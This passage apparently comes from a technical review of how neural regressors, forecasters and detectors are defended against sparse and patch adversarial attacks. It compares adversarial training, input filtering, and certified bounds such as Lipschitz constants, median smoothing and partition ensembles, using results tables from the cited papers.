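No column of the Jacobian can be longer than the matrix's norm, so lowering the norm also lowers the limit on how far a small change to one input can move the output. Penalising the norm in an extra phase after normal training reduced its average on a digit classifier from 0.14 to 0.03. The tests covered only classifiers, but one of the attacks, the saliency-map method of Papernot and colleagues, was sparse. The penalty beat the rival defences against two dense attacks, though the paper describes it only as competitive against the sparse one.

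### Forecasters trained with noise or against an attacker

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they tested their defences on forecasters under sparse attacks. Their smoothing defence makes many copies of the past readings, multiplies each reading by a random factor close to 1, and averages the resulting forecasts. They also train the forecaster on noisy readings so that it can cope with the noise.

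Their other defence, mini-max training, uses a learned attacker modelled on their probabilistic attack. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the forecaster fixed and adjust the attacker to increase the squared forecast error.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and adjust the forecaster to give the true future values a higher probability, despite the altered history.

The training attacker changes up to five series on average. The forecaster's owner doesn't know which series a real attacker would target, so the training attacker may alter any of them, including the one whose forecast matters.

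The table gives the weighted quantile loss for DeepVAR. The clean figures come from the deterministic test and differ slightly from the clean figures in the probabilistic test.

| Dataset | Defence | No attack | Deterministic, 1 series | Deterministic, 5 series | Probabilistic, 1 series | Probabilistic, 5 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | None | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
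| Electricity | Smoothing | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Electricity | Mini-max | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Traffic | None | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Traffic | Smoothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Traffic | Mini-max | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Taxi | None | 1.21 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Taxi | Smoothing | 1.26 | 1.35 | 2.01 | 1.35 | 1.89 |
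| Taxi | Mini-max | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.69 |
| Wikipedia | None | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia | Smoothing | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Wikipedia | Mini-max | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

A defended model can have a lower loss under attack than an undefended one even when the attack adds more to its loss. On the electricity data, the deterministic attack on one series added 0.056 to the undefended model's loss, 0.065 to the smoothed model's and 0.084 to the mini-max model's. Both defended models still had a lower loss under this attack, but only because they forecast better on clean data. Under the probabilistic attack on one series, both did worse than the undefended model.

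Mini-max training helped most when the attacker changed many series. With five traffic series altered, it kept the loss at 0.17 to 0.19, below the undefended model's loss on clean data. It lowered the loss on clean data for three datasets but raised it by 42% for Wikipedia. The mini-max model also did better on Wikipedia under attack than without one, which suggests it had adapted to altered histories and become less accurate on normal ones.

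The averaging step in smoothing seems to contribute little. Liu and colleagues also tested a forecaster trained on noisy readings without averaging. On the electricity data, its loss was 0.23 when clean, and under the deterministic attack it was 0.29 with one series altered and 0.56 with five, almost the same as with smoothing. Tripling the noise lowered the smoothed model's loss with nine altered series from 0.83 to 0.73, but raised its clean loss from 0.22 to 0.31, which is worse than the clean loss with no defence.

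Whether mini-max training appears to help can depend on the error measure. When the deterministic attack altered five electricity series, the model trained this way had a slightly lower quantile loss than the undefended model, but its average forecast was off by 96% of the true value, compared with 75% without the defence. Under the probabilistic attack, which resembles the one used in training, its average forecast was off by 70%, compared with 121% without the defence.

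Mini-max did even worse on Informer. With five traffic series altered, it raised the mean squared error from 0.34 to 0.46, whereas smoothing lowered it to 0.26. Without alterations, the error was 0.055 with no defence, 0.064 with mini-max and 0.049 with smoothing.

### Why training on small dense changes may not help

Adversarial training generates attacks during training and trains the network to give the right output despite them. The usual version for images lets an attack change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range, about 3%. A sparse attack can turn a black pixel white, a far larger change than the training attacks can make to any pixel. A regressor's output could stay nearly constant for changes within that 3% and shift sharply for larger ones, and the training would not reveal the problem.

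Training against dense attacks can make a sparse attack stronger. For example, a linear regressor with one output and 3,072 inputs might have a derivative of 0.01 for each input. Moving every input by 8/255 then shifts the output by 0.96. If training instead produces a regressor with a derivative of 5 for one input and 0 for the rest, the same dense attack shifts the output by only 0.16, so the new regressor looks six times as robust. But moving its one sensitive input across its full range shifts the output by 5, compared with 0.01 for the same change in the original regressor.

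The measured evidence comes from classifiers. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu developed a sparse gradient attack fast enough to use during training. It splits the perturbation into a colour change for every pixel and a mask that selects the pixels to alter. Gradient methods can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack gives each pixel a continuous score, selects the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, and updates both scores and colour changes by gradient steps. If the selection stops changing, the attack draws new random scores. During training, it runs for 20 steps on each batch of images and changes more pixels than the later tests allow.

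The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 photographs that still get the right label under attack. The attacker can change 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any legal colour and uses the standard combination of two gradient attacks and a random search.

| Attacks used in training | Networks | Correct, clean | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Dense, $\ell_\infty$ limit | 4 | 84.6–92.4 | 5.3–6.7 |
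| Dense, $\ell_2$ limit | 4 | 89.8–95.2 | 4.9–14.1 |
| $\ell_1$ limit | 2 | 76.2–80.7 | 16.8–16.9 |
| PGD₀, an older sparse attack | 2 | 77.5–90.0 | 2.4–4.5 |
| Sparse-PGD | 2 | 84.5–89.8 | 36.2–61.7 |

Training on dense attacks gave almost no protection here. Training on $\ell_1$-limited attacks did somewhat better, perhaps because those attacks are fairly sparse. The best network in the last row was trained with TRADES, which balances clean accuracy against robustness. Its clean accuracy was only about four points lower than with ordinary training.

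The arrangement of the changed pixels matters too. That type of network, trained on scattered pixels, labelled only 27% of images correctly when the attacker changed a single patch of 5 by 5 pixels, compared with 56% for a network trained on such patches.

Zhong and Liu also used the attack against the detector YOLOv8 but did not train a defended version. It is an open question how well such training would work on a regressor, with the output shift as the loss, because the network would have to keep every output number close to its original value.

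### Retesting with an attack built for the defence

A fair test of a defence needs an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. An attack computed for an undefended network exploits that network's weaknesses, which the defence may only move elsewhere. A defence can also make perturbations harder to find without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. For example, a regressor that rounds its output to whole numbers has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a gradient attack gets no guidance, even though a large change to one input may still move the output a long way.

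Testing a network only against a weaker attack can greatly overstate its robustness. One network trained on PGD₀ classified 56% of images correctly under PGD₀, but only 2.4% under the combined attack. The gap was smaller for the best network in the table, which classified 82% correctly under Sparse-PGD alone and 62% when *Sparse-RS*, a random search that needs no gradients, was added. Even 62% may be too high, because the random search was still finding new failures when it reached its limit of 10,000 steps.

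Nguyen and Raff gave their attacker the weights of each defended network, and Gupta and colleagues ran their Jacobian attack on the normalised networks. Both defences leave an ordinary network whose gradients an attacker can compute, so these were reasonable adaptive tests, although neither included a gradient-free attack. Nguyen and Raff chose the strength of their penalty to minimise error under the same attack they used for their reported results, which favours the defence.

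Liu and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed their attacks for each defended forecaster. If they reused perturbations from the undefended model, the results would overstate the protection. An attacker who knows about the smoothing would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the readings, since the defended forecast is an average.

### Filtering inputs and removing patches

Some defences try to clean the network's input rather than change the network. *IPG* (2025) describes how this can work for patches. A patch tends to produce a dense cluster in a saliency map, which the defence can locate and fill in from the surrounding area. *IPG* itself trains detectors on patches instead. A patch can appear at so many positions that making a new one for every training step is impractical.

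Filling in a patch is riskier for a depth network than for an object detector. A detector may still find a pedestrian if the filter has replaced part of the coat with an estimate, but a depth network has to return a distance for every pixel, including the estimated ones. These filters also rely on the changed pixels being close together, so they may miss scattered ones.

The largest recent comparison, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), covers only detectors. It tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. Attacks adapted to the defence substantially evaded existing methods. Defences that use complex or random models, or that rely on properties common to all patches, resisted relatively well. Accuracy in locating the patch was a poor guide to a defence's performance, and the detector's precision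 on the attacked object was a much better one.

*DisPatch* (2025) is one of the complex defences. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to regenerate the picture with ordinary content in place of the patch, and then applies a correction step. This works without prior knowledge of what a patch looks like. The paper reports strong results even against adaptive attacks, but its measures are mean average precision and how often attacks succeed in creating false objects. As with the attacks on detectors, these scores don't isolate how far the box coordinates moved.

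*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tests a defence on true regressors, then attacks the defended networks again. Stereo networks estimate distance from the offset between matching points in two camera images. The paper's attack, PatchHunter, searches over patterns such as chessboards with holes instead of adjusting individual pixels. Adversarial training would have to train a search agent in its inner loop, so the paper tries a defence that needs less computation, fine-tuning the networks on images containing patterns that PatchHunter has already found. The fine-tuned networks strongly resisted those patterns. When PatchHunter searched again against the fine-tuned networks, the protection carried over only partly to the new patterns.

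## What can be proven about the largest output shift

A defence that resists every attack tried so far may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate gives a limit on the output shift that holds for every perturbation in a stated set, including those that no attack has found.

The Jacobian at the clean input can't provide an upper bound on the output shift. For example, the regressor $f(x_1)=\max(0,\,100x_1-5)$ has zero derivative at $x_1=0$ and stays flat until $x_1$ passes 0.05, so a linear approximation there gives no shift. Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by 5.

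### Changing the inputs one at a time

A valid limit on the output shift must account for every point the attacker could reach. If each input may move by at most $\varepsilon$, those points lie in a box around $x$. Let $L_i$ be an upper bound on the length of Jacobian column $i$ over the box.

Now apply the perturbation one input at a time. While input $i$ moves and the others stay still, the output moves by at most $L_i$ per unit of change, so this step shifts it by at most $L_i|\eta_i|$. By the triangle inequality, the total shift can't exceed the sum of the steps:

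$$\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|_2\ \le\sum_{i:\,\eta_i\neq0}L_i\,|\eta_i|$$

The points between the steps also lie in the box, so the constants apply there too. If an attacker can choose any $k$ inputs, the certificate is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ largest constants.

The four-input network used earlier had column lengths of 3, 1.41, 2.83 and 2.24 at $x$. Suppose they never exceed $L=(3.5,\,1.6,\,3.0,\,2.5)$ within the box. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two changed inputs, the output can't shift by more than 0.1 × (3.5 + 3.0) = 0.65. The longest-columns limit at $x$ alone was 0.583, but the real network could exceed it.

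A single constant for the whole network gives a different limit. If the Jacobian never stretches any vector more than fivefold within the box, then $k$ changes of at most 0.1 shift the output by at most $5\times0.1\times\sqrt{k}$. For two inputs this is 0.71, which is worse than the 0.65 from adding up the separate constants. For all four it is 1.00, slightly better than 1.06. Both limits are valid, so a defender can compute both and use the smaller.

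### Computing the constants

The easiest way to get $L_i$ is from the weights. In a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_m$, no activation has a slope above 1, so

$$L_i=\|W_m\|\cdots\|W_2\|\;\|W_1e_i\|_2$$

is a valid constant for input $i$. Here $\|W_l\|$ is a spectral norm and $W_1e_i$ is column $i$ of the first weight matrix. The calculation takes little time, and the result holds for changes of any size.

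The constant $L_1$ can also be far too large. For example, a network might have two hidden units that both receive input 1 with a weight of 2, and an output that subtracts the second unit from the first. The formula gives $L_1=\sqrt2\times2\sqrt2=4$. But the derivative can only be 2, −2 or 0, depending on which units are on, so 2 is also a valid constant. If both units stay on throughout the box, their effects cancel and the true constant is 0. A tighter method must work out which units can switch within the box and how their effects combine, which takes much more computation. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) describes the same trade-off, saying that bounds built function by function are too loose, while methods that analyse the whole network at once need too much computation for larger networks.

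Taking the largest derivative found at many data points requires less computation, but the result may be below the true maximum. It therefore cannot be used in a certificate, which needs a value at or above that maximum. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) measures sensitivity to each input variable this way. The method is useful for ranking the variables, but an attacked input need not resemble any point in the dataset.

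*Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm* (2024) studies a network whose layers follow the steps of an iterative algorithm. It bounds how far the output can move when the starting point changes and when the data change, with separate constants for these groups of inputs. The constant for the data alone is smaller than the joint constant, so the proven maximum shift is lower for an attacker who can change only the data. However, each group is a whole input signal, and bounding the effect of a sparse attack would require the same analysis for single pixels or fields.

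Even with exact constants, the limit can be too high because it adds up column lengths as if all the columns pointed the same way. It also grows at least in proportion to the size of the allowed change. If the attacker can move each input by 1 instead of 0.1, the limit rises from 0.65 to at least 6.5, and possibly more because the larger box may contain steeper regions.

### The median of many noisy copies

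Median smoothing doesn't require access to the regressor's weights or derivatives. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in each copy, runs the regressor on them, and returns the median output. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and proved a limit on how far an attacker can move the median.

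Choose a threshold $t$, and let $p$ be the share of noisy copies of the clean input whose output is at most $t$. The attacked median can exceed $t$ only if the attack pushes this share below one half. A perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $R$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $R$. In the worst case, the outputs above $t$ all lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. Only the noise along the direction of movement then matters, and the share falls from $p$ to

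$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This is still at least one half whenever $p\ge\Phi(R/\sigma)$. The same argument works in the other direction, so the attacked median must lie between two percentiles of the clean outputs, $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$.

To apply this to a sparse attack, the defender converts the attack into an $\ell_2$ length. Changing $k$ values by at most $\varepsilon$ each gives $R\le\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. For example, changing the three colour values of one pixel by 0.1 each gives $R=0.173$. With noise of $\sigma=0.25$, $R/\sigma$ is 0.69, and the attacked median lies between about the 24th and 76th percentiles of the clean outputs.

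The width of that interval depends on the regressor. If a model's noisy predictions for a house are normally distributed around \$300,000 with a standard deviation of \$8,000, the median can move by at most \$5,500. A model whose predictions vary more under noise has a wider interval, and the defender can learn its width only by running the model on the noisy copies.

Sampling widens the interval further. With 2,000 copies, the defender has to use roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles of the sample to cover the true 24th and 76th with 99.999% confidence.

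Large changes are the main problem. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white gives $R=1$ and a ratio of 4, so the limits become the 0.003rd and 99.997th percentiles. The defender would need about 360,000 copies to estimate them at the same confidence, and the interval would include almost every output the model gave under noise. More noise lowers the ratio but also hides more of the image. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing can certify only an $\ell_2$ ball. Such a ball includes dense perturbations that a sparse attacker can't make.

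### Averaging instead of taking the median

Smoothing for classifiers usually averages class scores or counts votes, which lie between 0 and 1. Chiang and colleagues showed that plain averaging works badly for regressors because the standard proof uses only the mean and the range of possible outputs. If house prices can run from 0 to \$1 million and the mean prediction is \$300,000, the proof guarantees only that the mean stays between \$112,000 and \$567,000 under the same attack, however closely the noisy predictions agree.

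Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, rescue the mean by also measuring the variance $C$ of the noisy outputs and the gradient $g$ of their average. For a regressor with one output, they prove that

$$\text{shift}\ \le\ \sqrt{C-\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2}\ \sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}\;+\;R\,\|g\|_2$$

The variance alone gives a limit of $\sqrt{C}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1}$, or about \$6,300 in the house example. If the model is nearly linear under the noise, the gradient accounts for almost all the variance and the limit falls to about \$5,500, the same as for the median. For predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, Zhang and Frank report much larger certified radii than those from $\alpha$-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme outputs before averaging.

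They also criticise $\alpha$-smoothing and a related method, RS-Reg, for guaranteeing that the smoothed output stays near the original model's output, even though the operator deploys the smoothed model. The new certificate is centred on the smoothed model's prediction, so the operator can compute it without knowing the true value.

The limit could be even tighter for sparse attacks. The term $R\|g\|_2$ corresponds to an attacker who moves every input along the gradient. For a given perturbation $\eta$, the derivation has $g^T\eta$ instead. If the attacker changes $k$ inputs by at most $\varepsilon$ each, this can't exceed $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute values in the gradient. Zhang and Frank use only the gradient's length because estimating every entry would take too many samples in high dimensions, but it might be practical for a flight record with 14 fields.

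But the exponential term makes large changes even harder to certify than with the median. For a ratio of 4, the variance-only limit is nearly 3,000 standard deviations, or \$24 million for the house.

### Certified boxes for object detectors

Chiang and colleagues applied median smoothing to object detectors. This is harder than smoothing a single number such as a house price, because a detector returns a list of varying length in no fixed order. If some noisy copies of an image list the dog first and others list the car first, the median of the first entry mixes the two. They therefore group the boxes by location and label, sort each group by position, and fill empty places with infinity. A box that vanishes in more than half of the copies then has an infinite median, so the certificate covers boxes that disappear as well as boxes that move.

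Each coordinate of the predicted box gets its own lower and upper limit. Combining these limits gives the 16 most extreme boxes. The detection is certified if the lowest IoU between any of these boxes and the true box is above 0.5 and the label can't change.

The experiments tested $\ell_2$ perturbations shorter than 0.36, using 2,000 noisy copies of each of 5,000 COCO photographs, with noise of 0.25. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that covers changing all three colours of four pixels by 0.1, or all three colours of one pixel by 0.2, but not turning a single black pixel white.

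| Detector | Average precision, original | Average precision, smoothed | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's precision on clean images by about a third, and almost none of the remaining precision was certified. These figures include a denoiser that cleans each noisy copy first. In a comparison on YOLOv3, removing the denoiser reduced the certified precision from 4.2% to 0.4%.

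The low certified precision may overstate the damage an attacker could do. An attack on the smoothed YOLOv3 within the permitted length lowered recall by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certificate is probably quite loose, but the attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies, so a stronger one might have lowered recall further.

Later work has used median smoothing outside detection. For example, *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) uses it, along with other smoothing methods, to protect watermarks, again under an $\ell_2$ limit.

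### Splitting the inputs among several models

Partitioning the inputs suits sparse attacks better because each input affects only one model. The defender divides the inputs into $T$ blocks, trains one model on each block, and returns the median of the $T$ predictions. An attacker who changes $k$ inputs can therefore corrupt at most $k$ of the predictions.

Suppose that 11 models give these clean predictions for a house, in thousands of dollars and in order:

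$$262,\ 281,\ 288,\ 293,\ 297,\ 300,\ 304,\ 309,\ 315,\ 330,\ 352$$

The median is the 6th value, \$300,000. To push it above the 8th value, \$309,000, the attacker needs six predictions above that value. Three are above it already, and corrupting two models brings the total to only five. The same count applies at the lower end, so with $k=2$ the attacked median stays between the 4th and 8th values, \$293,000 and \$309,000. With $k=5$ it can reach any value from \$262,000 to \$352,000, and with $k=6$ it has no guaranteed bound.

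The limits do not depend on the size of each change, so they are the same whether an attacker enters a floor area of zero or a billion square metres. However, every processing step must keep the blocks separate. If the software first rescales each image by its average brightness, changing one pixel alters the input of every model and the proof fails.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, proved the general rule for medians. If $n$ of $T$ predictions are at or below a threshold, with $T$ odd, an attacker can change $n-(T+1)/2$ of them arbitrarily without pushing the median above it. In the example, eight predictions are below \$310,000, which gives 8 − 6 = 2. They also showed that certificates for voting classifiers carry over to regressors, because each prediction can be treated as a vote on whether the value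 is above the threshold, and the median is above it exactly when the majority votes yes. The paper concerns attackers who tamper with training records, so its ensembles split the records instead of the inputs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, split the inputs to protect against changed features in both the training data and the record under test. They tested this on two regression tasks. One predicts temperature from 128 features and counts a prediction as correct if it is within 3°C. The other predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 352 features, with a tolerance of 15%.

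| Task | Correct, single model | Correct, 21 models | Features covered, 21 models | Correct, random ablation | Features covered, random ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 92.7% | 76.1% | 4 | 75.2% | 1 |
| House prices | 88.1% | 65.5% | 3 | 67.2% | 1 |

"Features covered" is a median over the test records. For at least half of the temperature records, the prediction stays within 3°C of the truth even if an attacker sets any four features to any values. This guaranteed interval is 6°C wide and centred on the true temperature, which is unknown when the model is in use, whereas the interval between the 4th and 8th predictions is available for every record.

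The number of models sets the balance between accuracy and protection. The next table gives the share of temperature records whose prediction is both correct and certified against the stated number of changed features.

| Changed features | 11 models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% |
| 1 | 78.9% |
| 2 | 70.6% |
| 3 | 58.9% |
| 4 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 19.4% |

With 31 models, the certificates cover many more changed features, and for 18.3% of records the guarantee holds with nine changed. But each model then uses only about four features, and only 67.1% of predictions are correct without an attack.

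These tests used boosted decision trees, not neural networks. The proof holds for any kind of model, but the accuracy figures may differ for other kinds. With linear models, the best median certificates were three features for temperature and two for house prices.

Hammoudeh and Lowd used neural networks only to classify images. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 13 pixels, with 62.4% of labels correct, compared with 95.4% for a single network. The certificate comes from a two-round vote between labels, which has no equivalent for a continuous output, so it doesn't show that an autoencoder could withstand 13 changed pixels.

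The median rule extends to a regressor with many outputs if the defender takes the median of each output separately. Since the same $k$ models are corrupted for every output, all the intervals hold at once. The difficulty is accuracy, because each of 11 autoencoders would have to rebuild a photograph from about 93 of its 1,024 pixels.

The best way to divide an image also depends on the attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave each network evenly spaced pixels, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division. With 11 networks, this scheme would give no guarantee against a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, because the patch would touch nine of the blocks. It would touch at most three if the blocks were vertical bands about three pixels wide, and the median would stay between the 3rd and 9th outputs.

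### Hiding inputs at random, and crowd counting

Random ablation, the comparison method in the temperature and house-price tests, trains one model that can work with most of its inputs hidden. For each prediction, the defender makes many copies that each keep $e$ of the $d$ inputs, chosen at random, and takes the median output. A copy misses all $k$ changed inputs with probability

$$q=\binom{d-k}{e}\Big/\binom{d}{e}$$

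The attack can alter at most a share $1-q$ of the outputs, so the attacked median lies within $100(1-q)$ percentile points of the clean median. If each copy keeps 45 of 128 features, one changed feature appears in 35% of the copies, and the attacked median stays between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the clean outputs. With two changed features, 58% of the copies contain at least one. That is more than half, so this simple argument gives no limit. Like the partition, the method works for changes of any size, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison used up to 100,000 copies for each prediction, while the partition runs each model once.

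*Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) applies random ablation to neural regressors that estimate a density map of a crowd and sum its values to get the number of people. The paper calls the defence certified, but its theorem bounds only the probability that the largest values in two density maps coincide. It does not bound the sum of the map, so it guarantees no interval for the count.

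The reported "certificate" results are errors measured under one attack. The table gives the mean absolute error, in number of people, with and without an 81-by-81-pixel patch, which covers about 1.25% of the image.

| Network | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68 | 312 | 75 | 247 |
| DA-Net | 72 | 147 | 90 | 141 |
| MCNN | 110 | 318 | 117 | 253 |
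| CAN | 62 | 386 | 74 | 347 |
| CMTL | 101 | 313 | 115 | 276 |

Retraining on ablated images, which keep only 45 pixels each, raised the clean error by 6% to 25%, and the patch still caused large errors. A network is unlikely to count a crowd this accurately from 45 pixels, and the paper describes ablation as a training step, so the networks were probably tested on whole images. In that case the input always included the patch, and the ablation argument doesn't apply.

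A real certificate would be possible in principle. By the paper's figures, a copy of the image that keeps 45 pixels misses the 81 by 81 patch 66% of the time. The median count over many such copies would stay between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the counts from copies of the clean image. For the largest patch tested (163 by 163 pixels), there would be no guarantee, because only 18% of copies would miss it. *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting* (2021) points out that patch certificates designed for classifiers don't transfer directly, because they rely on class labels and probabilities.

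### Forecasts from several series

Liu and colleagues present their smoothing of multivariate forecasts as a certified defence that extends earlier work on single series. However, the losses they report under attack are measurements and don't give the width of a guaranteed interval.

An $\ell_2$ certificate is poorly suited to their attack. Falsifying one series means changing 96 readings, so changing each by $a$ gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of $9.8a$. With ordinary Gaussian noise, keeping the median between the 24th and 76th percentiles would require $a$ to be at most 7% of the noise's standard deviation, but their attacker may change a reading by half of the largest past observation.

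Partitioning by series would avoid this, since one falsified series corrupts only one model, however large the changes are. It would also lose less accuracy than usual, because the attacker here leaves the target series alone and every model could use it. With nine other series, nine models could each use the target and one of the others. If two series were then falsified, the median would stay between the 3rd and 7th lowest of the original forecasts. This bound follows from the median rule, but the accuracy of such an ensemble is untested.

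### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three main methods, using noise of 0.25 for the smoothing and 11 models for the partition.

| | Input-by-input constants | Median smoothing | Partition and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | The weights | The outputs | Separate models trained on each block |
| Cost of a prediction | One run, plus computing the constants | Thousands of runs | One run of each model |
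| Strength of the guarantee | Certain | Holds with a chosen confidence | Certain |
| Three values changed by 0.1 | 0.1 × the three largest constants | 24th to 76th percentile | 3rd to 9th output |
| One value changed by 1 | 1 × the largest constant | 0.003rd to 99.997th percentile | 5th to 7th output |

Input-by-input constants suit small networks and small changes, and they don't alter the model or its accuracy. Smoothing suits a large existing model that the defender can't retrain, as long as the changes are faint. Of the three methods, only the partition is likely to give a useful limit against an attacker who can set a few inputs to any value, but it reduces the model's accuracy. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no certificate designed for sparse attacks on neural regressors, though it didn't specifically cover newer work on crowd counting or on patches against detectors.

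None of these methods can protect an input that the prediction truly depends on, such as the inlet velocity of the heat exchanger. A partition would give the velocity to one of 11 models, and the median would be safe from a false reading largely because it would also be insensitive to correct readings. To protect such an input without losing its information, the operator needs a second, independent measurement of the same quantity.
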